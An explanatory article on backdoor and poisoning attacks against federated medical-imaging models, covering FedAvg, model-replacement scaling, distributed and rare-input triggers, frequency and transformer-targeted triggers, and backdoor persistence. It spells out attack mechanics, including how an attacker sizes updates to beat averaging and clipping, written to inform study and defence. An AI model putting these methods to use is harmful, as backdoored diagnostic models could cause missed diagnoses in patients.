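# Backdoor attacks in federated learning for medical imaging, including federated image synthesis

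## How hospitals train a shared imaging model, and what a backdoor is

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. In medical imaging, the organisations are usually hospitals, and the model is a neural network that classifies X-rays, outlines organs or tumours on scans, or produces synthetic images. Each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own patients' images, which stay at the hospital. It then sends the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to a coordinating computer, which combines the parameters from all the hospitals into one shared model.

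The coordinator therefore cannot check what a hospital trained on, and a backdoor attack exploits this. A hospital, or someone who has broken into its systems, can train its copy of the model to give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular mark and to work properly otherwise. If that behaviour survives the combining step, every hospital in the group receives it with the next version of the model. The example used throughout is a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. The backdoored model finds the pneumonia in the plain image but answers "normal" when a small white patch is added to the corner.

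### One round of training

The method and most of its vocabulary come from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a Google paper that proposed it for mobile phones. A participant, or client, is any site that trains the shared model on its own data, which here means a hospital. A server coordinates the training, which proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it for a fixed amount of time on local images, working in small batches and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch in the direction that lowers the error. The participants then upload their new parameters, and the server averages them to produce the starting model for the next round.

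The averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of participants, $n_k$ the number of training images at participant $k$, $n$ the total across all participants, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ the parameters that participant $k$ sends back. Larger hospitals count for more. Most of the security literature works with the update, which is the change a participant made, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. Since the weights add up to one, the same rule in terms of updates is

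$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Suppose four hospitals hold 10,000 chest X-rays between them, and take a single parameter whose value at the start of the round is 0.40.

| Hospital | X-rays | Weight | Value sent back | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 | +0.02 | +0.010 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.46 | +0.06 | +0.018 |
| C | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.003 |
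| D | 500 | 0.05 | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.020 |

The weighted updates sum to +0.045, so the new shared value is 0.445. Hospital D has a twentieth of the images but moved the parameter further than any other hospital because its own change was so large. The formula gives a small hospital's update less weight but doesn't limit how large that update can be, so an attacker can gain influence by magnifying an update before uploading it. The weights may also be unreliable, because the server usually relies on each hospital to report how many images it holds.

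Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a useful model if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The second result is relevant to FedAvg because FedAvg gives all participants the same starting parameters in every round.

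McMahan and colleagues designed the method for clients with unequal amounts of dissimilar data. They did not address hostile clients, listing those that "send corrupted updates" among the practical issues beyond the paper's scope. They considered it a privacy advantage that the server does not need to know which client sent an update, but this also makes poisoned updates harder to trace.

*Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (Ding, Knoll and colleagues, 2026) describes how two hospitals, in Utrecht and Heidelberg, trained a network to outline abdominal organs on CT scans of children with cancer, so that radiotherapy can spare those organs. In each round both sites trained for five epochs (an epoch is a fixed block of training), and the final model took 200 rounds, or 1,000 epochs. Firewalls prevented the two sites from connecting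 directly, so the Heidelberg machine uploaded its parameters to a cloud storage service. A stand-in client on the Utrecht network collected them and passed them to the server, and the averaged model went back the same way. These transfers took less than 3 percent of the training time. Apart from the parameters, the sites exchanged only some summary statistics about their scans, which they used to agree on the design of the network.

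### Why hospitals use the method

The simplest reason is that patient images are hard to move. According to the review *Clinical AI in Radiology*, the American health privacy law HIPAA and the European GDPR allow hospitals to collaborate but require safeguards and formal approvals that many institutions are unable or unwilling to work through. Hospitals also worry about breaches and about losing control over who uses their records. Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, an October 2026 article about a Canadian network still in development, lists both concerns among others.

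Hospitals may have to collaborate to train models for rare conditions. Half of Europe's paediatric oncology centres each irradiate fewer than 25 children a year, Ding and colleagues note, which is too few to train a reliable network. The gain from collaboration can be large. In 2022 Pati and colleagues used federated learning across 71 institutions to improve a public algorithm that outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. According to *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, the overlap between the algorithm's outlines and the reference outlines rose by about 25 percent.

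Federations of this kind are still uncommon. According to a figure cited by Ding and colleagues, only 5.2 percent of published healthcare studies on federated learning involve a real deployment. In most of the rest, researchers simulate a federation by splitting one dataset into pieces on their own computers and treating each piece as a hospital. Nearly everything known about attacks also comes from simulations.

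However, the infrastructure for real deployments is growing. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres, launched a shared federated platform in October 2025 after a year of work, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its backers. In February 2026, a centre at King's College London and Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust released FLIP, an open-source platform developed within Britain's National Health Service. The announcement, from a commercial partner, deepc (2026), concerns software for building models rather than a model in clinical use.

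Some projects keep images at each hospital but do not use FedAvg. According to a press release, idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), an international team adapted a chest X-ray model to newborns with almost 3,000 images from 30 intensive care units in 20 countries. The model estimates whether a breathing tube is in the right place, and its average error fell from 4.30 cm to 0.67 cm. The team trained it on one hospital's data after another, so there was no averaging that might dilute a bad contribution and no set of parallel updates for a server to compare. Findings about attacks on FedAvg do not automatically apply to this kind of training.

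### Heterogeneity

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how people label their images. This is called heterogeneity. Machine learning papers often call the data "non-IID", meaning that the hospitals' images do not look like random draws from one common pool.

The university centres in Utrecht and Heidelberg treat the same childhood cancers, but their data differed. Utrecht had 229 scans and Heidelberg had 81. All the Utrecht children lay on their backs, while 32 of the Heidelberg scans were of children lying on their left side. Contrast agent, which brightens blood vessels and organs, was present in 18 of the Utrecht scans (about 8 percent) and 25 of the Heidelberg scans (about 31 percent). The typical slice was 2 mm thick in Utrecht and 3 mm in Heidelberg. The labels were also uneven, because the researchers used an earlier model's output wherever clinicians had not outlined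 an organ.

Because of these differences, a network trained at one centre alone did significantly worse at the other on four to seven of the nine organs that Ding and colleagues evaluated. Among 16 patients who had lost a kidney to surgery, the Heidelberg network outlined the missing kidney in ten cases, the Utrecht network in three and the federated network in two. On the main measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, the federated network's average advantage over the local ones was only 0.003 to 0.007, so the benefit was mostly steadier behaviour on unfamiliar patients. The members of a federation may not benefit equally, either. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the method's drawbacks, along with operational complexity and privacy risks.

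Heterogeneity makes attacks harder to detect because honest updates also differ from one another. In the table above, hospital D sent back a value far from all the others. It may be an attacker, or it may be a children's hospital whose X-rays differ from the rest, in which case its update is the most valuable of the four. The server receives only parameters, which don't easily distinguish the two cases. A rule that discards unusual updates will therefore sometimes exclude data from the very patients the hospitals collaborated to help.

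### Backdoors and other poisoning

Suppose hospital D is an attacker. It takes some of its pneumonia X-rays, pastes a small white square into the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels from "pneumonia" to "normal". It then mixes them with its ordinary images and trains as usual. The easiest way for the model to lower its error on this mixture is to learn two rules: judge images without the square by signs of disease, and label any image with the square "normal", whatever the lungs look like. The second rule is simple to learn because the square is identical in every image, while pneumonia varies. A small bright shape in the corner also attracts little attention, because radiographers routinely put left and right markers near the edge of an X-ray.

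The square is the trigger, and the backdoor is the planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries the trigger. The attacker therefore needs one opportunity during training and another when the model is in use, because someone has to put the square on the target patient's X-ray, either by editing the file or by placing an object in front of the detector. Studies of backdoors tend to concentrate on training and assume the trigger can be added later.

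So far hospital D has changed only its training data, which is called data poisoning. Its local training and upload ran as they would at an honest site. In model poisoning, the attacker also changes the local training or the update itself. Hospital D might train for longer than agreed on the patched images, add a penalty that keeps its parameters close to those of an honest participant, or multiply its update before sending it. Model poisoning gives the attacker more power but requires control over the training software, whereas anyone who can alter files in the image archive can poison the data, possibly without the hospital's knowledge.

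An attacker can also use data poisoning or model poisoning for cruder purposes than a backdoor. If hospital D shuffles its labels at random, or uploads random numbers in place of trained parameters, the shared model gets worse on everybody's X-rays. This is untargeted poisoning, which lowers the model's quality on all inputs and needs no trigger. Some attacks fall between untargeted poisoning and a backdoor. For example, hospital D could relabel its pneumonia images as "normal" without adding any square, and the shared model would then tend to miss pneumonia in ordinary patients. This data poisoning has a specific aim, but it is not a backdoor because it has no trigger.

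Papers often use "backdoor" for all of these, which matters because the attacks leave different evidence. Hospitals that test the shared model on their own patients will notice if untargeted poisoning has ruined it, but they will not notice a backdoor triggered by the white square, since none of their test images contains one. Showing that a defence restores a damaged model's accuracy therefore does not show that it removes a backdoor, and measuring only image quality or overall accuracy does not show whether a backdoor is present.

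### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. In the running example, a tester would paste the square onto X-rays of patients with pneumonia and measure the share that the model labels "normal". The tester would exclude healthy patients, because "normal" is the right answer for them and including them would inflate the rate.

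The figures below are invented, for a test set of 800 normal X-rays and 200 with pneumonia.

| Model | Normal X-rays classified correctly | Pneumonia X-rays classified correctly | Clean accuracy | Patched pneumonia X-rays classified as normal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 740 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 92.0% | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Backdoored | 738 of 800 | 177 of 200 | 91.5% | 190 of 200 | 95% |
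| Always answers "normal" | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80.0% | 200 of 200 | 100% |

Clean accuracy alone does not reveal the backdoor, because two training runs without an attack could easily differ by the same half a percentage point. The attack success rate alone is also misleading. It is highest for the last model, which has no backdoor, since the square makes no difference to its answers. That model is useless, and it reaches 80 percent clean accuracy only because four fifths of the test patients are healthy. On medical data, where disease is often rare, reports of clean accuracy should also give the share of sick patients the model finds.

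The honest model misses one pneumonia in ten with or without the square, so its attack success rate is 10 percent even though nobody attacked it. An attack success rate of 15 percent would mean very little compared with that baseline, but it would be a real effect if the honest model missed only one case in a hundred. A reported rate is hard to interpret unless the same study also gives the rate for a model that nobody attacked.

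### Models that produce images

Hospitals also train models that generate images, and two designs dominate. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates which are real. As the discriminator gets better at telling them apart, its estimates provide the signal for correcting the generator, and after many repetitions the generated X-rays look like those in the training set. The generator never receives a real image and learns about X-rays only through the discriminator, which makes the discriminator an obvious place to attack.

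A diffusion model is trained to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to pure static, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new image, the network starts from pure static and removes noise over many small steps until it has produced an X-ray that was not in the training set. Both designs can take instructions, such as a label ("pneumonia") or another image. When the instruction is an image, the task is called image translation, for example turning an MRI scan into the CT scan that the same patient would probably have had.

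A hospital may be able to share synthetic images where it could not share the originals, because a generated X-ray need not show any actual patient. This does not fully protect patients' privacy, since a generator can memorise some of its training images and reproduce them. Synthetic images can also enlarge a small dataset. A hospital with forty cases of a rare disease can generate several hundred more and train a diagnostic model on the enlarged set. The additional images contain no information about the disease beyond what the generator learned from real ones, which is a good reason to train the generator across many hospitals.

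Translation is also useful in radiotherapy, where planners need a CT scan to calculate the dose. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have trained federated models that produce synthetic CT images of the head and neck. These images could in some cases replace an additional scan and spare the patient its radiation, according to idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026). The group also examined whether an outsider could reconstruct individual patients' images from a trained model.

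An attack on a model that generates images targets the content of those images, and so affects diagnosis only indirectly. The attacker might make the model leave a tumour out of a synthetic CT or generate X-rays too poor to use. The damage can also spread beyond the federation. If hospital D trains a shared generator on pneumonia X-rays that carry the white square and the label "normal", the generator may learn to draw the square in images with that label. A hospital outside the federation that uses the generated images to train its own pneumonia classifier could then acquire the backdoor.

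## How one participant's backdoor survives averaging

In the earlier example, Hospital D had a twentieth of the X-rays but moved the shared parameter further than any other hospital, because FedAvg does not limit the size of an update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses this weakness to let one participant plant a backdoor in a single round. Most later research on the subject either builds on this attack or tries to stop it. How likely the attack is to succeed against a group of hospitals depends largely on what the attacker controls and how many honest hospitals are in the group.

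### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can change images and labels but not the training software, and so is limited to data poisoning. This attacker could be anyone who can write to the image archive, such as a data manager with a grudge, a contractor who supplies labels, or an intruder on a compromised workstation.

A stronger attacker controls the computer that runs the local training, and can therefore carry out any form of model poisoning. This attacker could be the machine's administrator, an outsider who has broken into it, or a partner that joined the federation in bad faith. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume such an attacker, who can choose the training data, change settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), edit the parameters before uploading them, and behave differently from one round to the next. The attacker does not control the averaging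 or the honest participants.

Some attackers control several sites. *CARVY-FL* (2026) distinguishes fake participants that an attacker adds to the federation from legitimate ones that an attacker has compromised. Fake participants are a serious problem when anyone with a phone can join. Hospitals usually know their partners, so an attacker seems more likely to compromise existing participants, perhaps through a supplier whose software runs at several hospitals. Researchers normally assume that most participants are honest. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) writes this as $m \leq \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, where $m$ is the number of malicious participants and $n$ the total, so at most one of four hospitals, or four of ten, can be malicious.

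An attacker could also control the server or the connection to it, as Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, although most research places the attacker at a participant. In the project between Utrecht and Heidelberg, for example, someone able to alter files unnoticed in the cloud storage service could have changed an update without entering either hospital.

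### Dilution

Suppose hospital D trains on its patched pneumonia X-rays and uploads the result without magnifying it. Its copy now has a working backdoor, but the server averages that copy with others that have none. If learning the backdoor moved some parameter by 0.10, the shared parameter moves by 0.025 in a federation of four equal hospitals and by 0.001 in one of a hundred. This shrinkage, called dilution, may leave the change too small to visibly affect how the shared model classifies a patched X-ray.

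Training at the honest hospitals then weakens what is left of the backdoor. Their data don't directly contradict it, because none of their images contain the white square, but each round of training shifts the parameters that encode it. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on something else. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, for both reasons, plain data poisoning worked very slowly, and only if the server selected the attacker often.

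Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, describe the contest with a simple model. They treat the honest participants as one group and the malicious ones, a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, as another, so the shared update is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{malicious}}$$

If the two groups pull a parameter in opposite directions, and the attacker's pull is $\beta$ times as strong as an honest one, the parameter moves the attacker's way only when $\alpha\beta > 1-\alpha$. One attacker among four equal hospitals therefore has to pull more than three times as hard as an honest hospital, and one among a hundred more than 99 times as hard. Real updates conflict in only some parameters, so these are worst cases for the attacker, but they explain why an attacker would want to magnify the update.

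### Model replacement

Call the model that the attacker wants everyone to receive $X$. It reads ordinary X-rays well and answers "normal" whenever it finds the white square. Bagdasaryan and colleagues work with a version of averaging in which the server can choose how far the shared model moves in each round:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k \in S} \Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of participants, $S$ is the set that took part in this round, and $\eta$ is the server's own learning rate. To find the update $\Delta_a$ that the attacker should send, set $w_{t+1} = X$ and rearrange:

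$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k$$

The attacker cannot calculate the last sum without seeing the honest updates. Late in training, however, the sum is small. The shared model has by then learned what the participants' data have in common, so each honest update mostly reflects peculiarities of one participant's images. These point in different directions and largely cancel, which leaves

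$$\Delta_a \approx \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

The attacker trains the backdoored model $X$ locally, subtracts the current shared model and multiplies the difference by the scale factor $n/\eta$. The server's averaging divides by the same number, so the shared model becomes approximately $X$. This is called model replacement. The approximation is poor early in training, because honest participants' updates are large and tend to point in similar directions, so their sum moves the shared model away from $X$.

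Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided 50,000 images among 100 simulated participants, and the server picked ten participants at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. With a scale factor of 100, one malicious update in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent. The rate then declined gradually, and clean accuracy did not fall. Data poisoning without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

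The success rate comes from a narrow test of 1,000 images, all rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. But model replacement also worked with a pixel pattern, which is closer to the white square. Plain poisoning left the rate at 10 percent, the level expected by chance with ten classes.

The paper also compares the two methods over many rounds. On the photographs, an attacker controlling 1 percent of participants did as well with model replacement as one controlling 20 percent did with data poisoning. In a second task, predicting the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, model replacement needed only eight malicious participants for a 50 percent success rate. Data poisoning needed far more, though the paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction and as 2.5 percent of participants, or about 2,000, in its results.

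### Why a small federation needs little scaling

The scale factor is the reciprocal of the weight that the averaging rule gives the attacker. The factor is 4 for four hospitals with equal weights and 100 for 100 participants who all take part. The photograph experiment also needed 100, even though only ten participants took part in each round, because the server's learning rate was low. If the server had simply averaged the ten models it received, a factor of 10 would have been enough.

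The difference matters for the most obvious defence, which is to shrink suspiciously large updates. Suppose the attacker's unscaled update is about as big as an honest one, and the server limits every update to three times the usual size of an honest update. The table shows how far one malicious update can move the shared model towards $X$.

| Equal participants in the round | Factor for full replacement | Distance moved without scaling | Distance moved under the limit |
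|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 3% |

The limit removes nearly all of the attacker's influence when there are a hundred participants, but only a quarter when there are four. The remaining three quarters may well be enough, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues still measured high success rates with scaling factors below the full value. A stricter limit would help, but it would also penalise honest hospitals with large updates, such as one with 5,000 X-rays, which takes ten times as many training steps per epoch as one with 500.

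A participant can also gain influence by lying about how much data it has. Under FedAvg, hospital D has 500 of the 10,000 X-rays, which gives it a weight of 0.05 and a scale factor of 20. If it falsely reports 9,500 X-rays, its weight rises to 0.5 and the factor falls to 2. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a software suite for comparing attacks and defences, gives every participant the same weight to prevent this. In a small federation, however, equal weights can help the attacker. They would raise hospital D's weight from 0.05 to 0.25 and reduce its factor from 20 to 4 without any false report.

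A small federation does make it harder for the attacker to hit $X$. The derivation assumed that honest updates cancel, but the three in a federation of four hospitals cancel less completely than the 99 in a federation of 100. If honest updates behaved like independent random changes of equal size, they would shift the average by about 0.43 times the size of one honest update with four hospitals, and by about 0.10 times with 100. An attacker that misses can try again if it takes part in the next round, though.

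Researchers disagree about how much scaling harms the model's performance on clean data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that it can significantly lower clean accuracy, and they argue that a careful attacker would never use it. In Lachnit and Karame's experiments, an attack that scales its updates sometimes wrecked the whole model. Both groups simulated 100 participants, with ten taking part in each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no harm even with factors larger than necessary, but they varied the factor in the word-prediction task, where 100 of roughly 80,000 users took part in each round. A factor of 4 should disturb the model less, but none of these experiments tested a federation that small.

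### Taking part in every round

In a federation of thousands of phones, any one phone is seldom selected for a training round. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) points out that, under random selection, the number of compromised participants in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution. If the server picks ten of 100 phones and ten of the 100 are malicious, about a third of the rounds include no attacker. At the same selection rate, a single malicious phone would take part in 20 of 200 rounds on average.

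Chen and colleagues think much of the literature has exaggerated the danger by ignoring this. Some attacks need at least four malicious participants in a round. By their calculation, an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 phones to be 99 percent sure of that. The chance that a particular phone takes part in five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. They re-ran six backdoor attacks with random selection, 1 to 10 percent malicious participants, no scaling, and differences in data, computing power and network quality. Several attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong became weak or erratic, and adding more attackers did not always help. But success rates remained high for several attacks on photographs and text.

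Federations of hospitals or banks, by contrast, are small groups whose members take part throughout the training, according to *BadFU* (2025). *Defending the Edge* (2025) simulates this arrangement with ten institutions that all contribute to every round, and notes that malicious ones then make up a larger share of each round's updates. An attacker is almost certain to take part in five consecutive rounds, rather than having a one in 100,000 chance.

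Some experiments that are unrealistic for phones are therefore fairly realistic for hospitals. Lachnit and Karame tabulated the settings of 15 papers on backdoor attacks, four of which placed an attacker in every round of the attack. In three of those four, the server drew ten participants per round from a pool of 100 or more. Having one attacker and nine honest participants in every round is reasonably close to a federation of ten hospitals, except that the same nine honest hospitals would take part each time.

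Regular participation also partly undoes dilution. Let $s$ be the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, from 0 when it is absent to 1 when it is as strong as in the attacker's own copy. Suppose the attacker has weight $p$ and uploads a fully backdoored model every round without scaling, while each honest hospital's training removes a fraction $f$ of the backdoor. If strengths averaged as parameters do, then

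$$s_{t+1} = p + (1-p)(1-f)\,s_t, \qquad s_{\text{final}} = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $f = 0.05$, one attacker among four equal hospitals raises the backdoor's strength to 0.71 in five rounds, and the strength levels off at 0.87. One attacker among a hundred never raises it above 0.17. Real networks change less smoothly than this, and a backdoor may appear suddenly once its strength passes some threshold. Still, the arithmetic suggests that in a small federation even the weakest attacker, who can only alter files in the archive, may succeed given enough rounds.

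Recent experiments support the idea that one attacker can be enough if it persists. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, replaces the single large update with a long series of small ones that resemble honest updates. The attack succeeded when the attacker controlled as little as 0.1 percent of participants, provided that it continued for enough rounds. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, gave a single malicious participant 50 rounds to attack, during which the server would select it about five times. They report success rates of 70 to 100 percent in most of their tests, which covered 12 defences and two sets of everyday photographs. A malicious hospital selected in every round could have as many opportunities in its first five rounds.

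### How long a backdoor lasts

The attacker may lose access, or the hospital may leave the federation, while the other participants continue training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the early rounds, when honest updates are large and overwrite the same parameters, soon disappeared, while those planted as the model approached its final state tended to last a long time.

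Lachnit and Karame use a measure called lifespan, which counts the rounds between the end of the attack and the last round in which the success rate exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{Span}_\gamma = \max\{\,t : \text{ASR}(w_t) > \gamma\,\} - t_0$$

Here $\text{ASR}$ is the attack success rate, $\gamma$ the threshold, usually 50 percent, and $t_0$ the round in which the attack ends.

Several papers from 2025 report backdoors that last long after the attack ends. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious participants attacked for 100 rounds, and the success rate stayed above 90 percent for the remaining 900 or so rounds of the experiment. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the attackers after 400 rounds. Its new backdoor remained strong under honest training, while two older types gradually faded. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which concerns surveillance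 systems, likewise found that honest rounds alone could not remove a backdoor, whose success rate could level off without disappearing.

These lifespans partly reflect how the researchers configured the honest participants. The original experiments on A3FL, an attack that adapts its trigger during training, cut the honest participants' learning rate sharply just as the attack began, so their training could do little to erase the backdoor. With those settings, Lachnit and Karame measured a lifespan of 994 rounds in a test that followed the model for only 1,000 rounds after the attack. When they gave the honest participants a higher learning rate, smaller batches and ten local epochs instead of two, the lifespan fell to between 0 and 8 rounds, depending on how the attacker adjusted, and clean accuracy stayed at about 85 percent. Both tests used FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to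 participants whose updates resemble one another. For another attack, Chameleon, the lifespan fell from 312 rounds to 0 without any defence.

Coding errors have also inflated some results. Dao and colleagues found that the official A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly weaker once they corrected this. Neurotoxin, which introduced a well-known method for making backdoors last, tested the backdoor on the same images used to train it.

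Better settings for the honest participants lowered A3FL's success rate during the attack from 95 percent to between 53 and 73 percent, but did not stop it. For hospitals, this figure may be more relevant than the backdoor's lifespan. Utrecht and Heidelberg trained their network for 200 rounds and then had a final model. If an attacker stays until the last round of such a project, there are no honest rounds afterward in which the backdoor could fade. Lifespan matters more for federations that keep updating a model after release.

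### Triggers split among several attackers

Attackers at several sites can divide the work, most simply by sharing the scaling. In a federation of ten equal hospitals, a single attacker must multiply its update by 10 to offset the averaging. Two attackers who upload matching updates need to multiply theirs by only 5, so each update looks less unusual.

In the distributed backdoor attack, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019, several attackers each train on one piece of the trigger. For example, four dishonest hospitals could each train the model to associate a different quarter of the white square with "normal". When the model is in use, an attacker adds the whole square, and the four associations reinforce one another. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, this attack has a higher success rate than a single backdoor.

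A later version, the full combination backdoor attack, also trains on combinations of pieces so that the backdoor lasts longer. A trigger with $m$ pieces has $2^m - 2$ incomplete combinations, which is 14 for four pieces and 510 for nine. If each attacker handles one combination, the attack soon needs more participants than anyone could plausibly control as pieces are added. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) spreads the combinations over however many attackers are available, which reduces the minimum for nine pieces from 510 attackers to nine.

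Even nine attackers is a lot for a federation of hospitals. If most members are honest, nine attackers require a federation of at least 19 hospitals, and the 14 attackers of the full combination method require at least 29. The original four-piece attack requires at least nine. A federation of four hospitals can have only one attacker, since a second would end the honest majority.

### Rare inputs as triggers

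The white square requires someone to alter the patient's X-ray once the model is in use. An edge-case backdoor avoids this by using a kind of image that occurs naturally but rarely. Neves gives the example of a model that labels Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks but recognises other aeroplanes correctly. A medical equivalent might use patients whose heart lies on the right side of the chest. The attacker would label their pneumonia X-rays "normal", so that the unusual anatomy acts as the trigger. However, the attacker cannot freely choose which patients are affected.

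Rarity also protects the backdoor from honest training. If other hospitals have many similar images with correct labels, their updates directly counteract the false rule, but if they have almost none, only general drift in the parameters can weaken it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected this was why their striped-wall backdoor outlasted the one for green cars, which more closely resembled the honest participants' images. In tests by Chen and colleagues on Texas100, a dataset of hospital discharge records, the edge-case attack remained consistently effective while three other attacks stayed much weaker. Those records are tables, so the result may not apply to scans.

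Because data are distributed unevenly, some hospitals hold nearly all of a federation's images of a certain kind. *BadFU* notes that compromising a single institution can therefore give an attacker significant influence over particular classes. Suppose a children's hospital supplies nearly all of the X-rays of newborns, and someone there mislabels the ones with pneumonia. The other hospitals' updates would do little to correct the error the model learns, and their test images would include too few newborns to reveal it.

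## Backdoors in federated diagnostic models: triggers and measured results

Researchers have planted backdoors in simulated federations that classify brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue samples, and have reported attack success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Some of the highest rates come from models that could no longer diagnose anything, and some of the lowest are no higher than ordinary error would produce. Interpreting these rates requires knowing what the trigger was, how many hospitals were malicious, and how the model behaved without the trigger.

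### What can serve as a trigger

A trigger must be something the attacker can reproduce in new images and a network can learn to recognise. The simplest kind is a patch. Coduri (2025), in *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to brain MRI scans, over the head rather than the black background. Khan, Chandio and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Federated Medical AI*, used a 24-by-24 patch in the bottom left corner of chest X-rays and tissue slides. A person could spot either patch, but a hospital training on thousands of archived images may never have anyone look through them.

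A frequency-domain trigger spreads a much fainter change over the whole image. Any image is mathematically a sum of striped wave patterns that differ in direction and fineness, and a Fourier transform calculates the strength of each one. The attacker slightly strengthens one or more of these waves and converts the result back into an image. Changing a single wave adds regular stripes:

$$x'(i,j) = x(i,j) + \varepsilon \cos\!\left(2\pi\left(\frac{u\,i}{H} + \frac{v\,j}{W}\right)\right)$$

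Here $x(i,j)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, $u$ and $v$ set the direction and spacing of the stripes, and $\varepsilon$ is their strength. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, no pixel changes by more than 2. A radiologist would probably not notice the stripes, but they are the same in every image, so a network can learn them. None of the federated experiments below reports using such a trigger.

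Other triggers are designed for a particular type of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, converts each into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information from all the tokens at every layer. In *Multi-Patch Grid Attack*, Sudheer, Deepak and colleagues designed a trigger for a transformer that divides a 64-by-64 image into 64 squares of 8 by 8 pixels. The trigger fills the four corner squares with a uniform bright grey and draws a cross one pixel wide through the centre, changing 383 of the 4,096 pixels. Because each corner patch fills its square exactly, the network receives the same content from that square in every triggered scan, whereas a patch that straddled several squares would leave part of the patient's image in each.

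An attacker could also introduce a trigger while the image is being taken. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies and calculates the image from them, so a single corrupted measurement can leave stripes across a whole slice. Radiographers would take these for a familiar fault. For an X-ray, someone could tape a small piece of metal to the patient's skin or choose an unusual exposure setting. This requires access to the examination room rather than the image archive. The trigger would vary more than a pasted square, because objects shift and turn between patients.

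Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, argue that researchers should test more natural triggers of this sort. In one of their experiments, the trigger for a hair-colour classifier was a pair of sunglasses added to portraits with image-editing software. A patch pasted into a corner looks unlike anything else in the data, so defences can isolate it more easily, and tests that use only patches may overstate a federation's security. They used images of faces and traffic signs, but the objection applies to most of the medical experiments too.

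### Triggers that nobody planted

Medical images contain many marks that have nothing to do with disease. Dermatologists photograph moles next to a ruler, radiographers place left and right markers on X-rays, and ultrasound machines print text over the picture. If the dermatologists at one hospital use a ruler mainly for moles that worry them, and most of that hospital's photographs with a ruler therefore show cancer, a network can lower its training error by treating the ruler as a sign of cancer. A network learns hospital D's white square in the same way. The ruler is not a backdoor, because nobody planted it, but adding one to a photograph could change the diagnosis.

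Federated training can correct such a shortcut or pass it on. If the other hospitals photograph every mole with a ruler, their updates will counteract the false rule. But if only one hospital has a mobile X-ray machine that prints "PORTABLE" on its images, and staff use it for patients too ill to leave their beds, no other hospital has images that would weaken the link between the word and severe disease.

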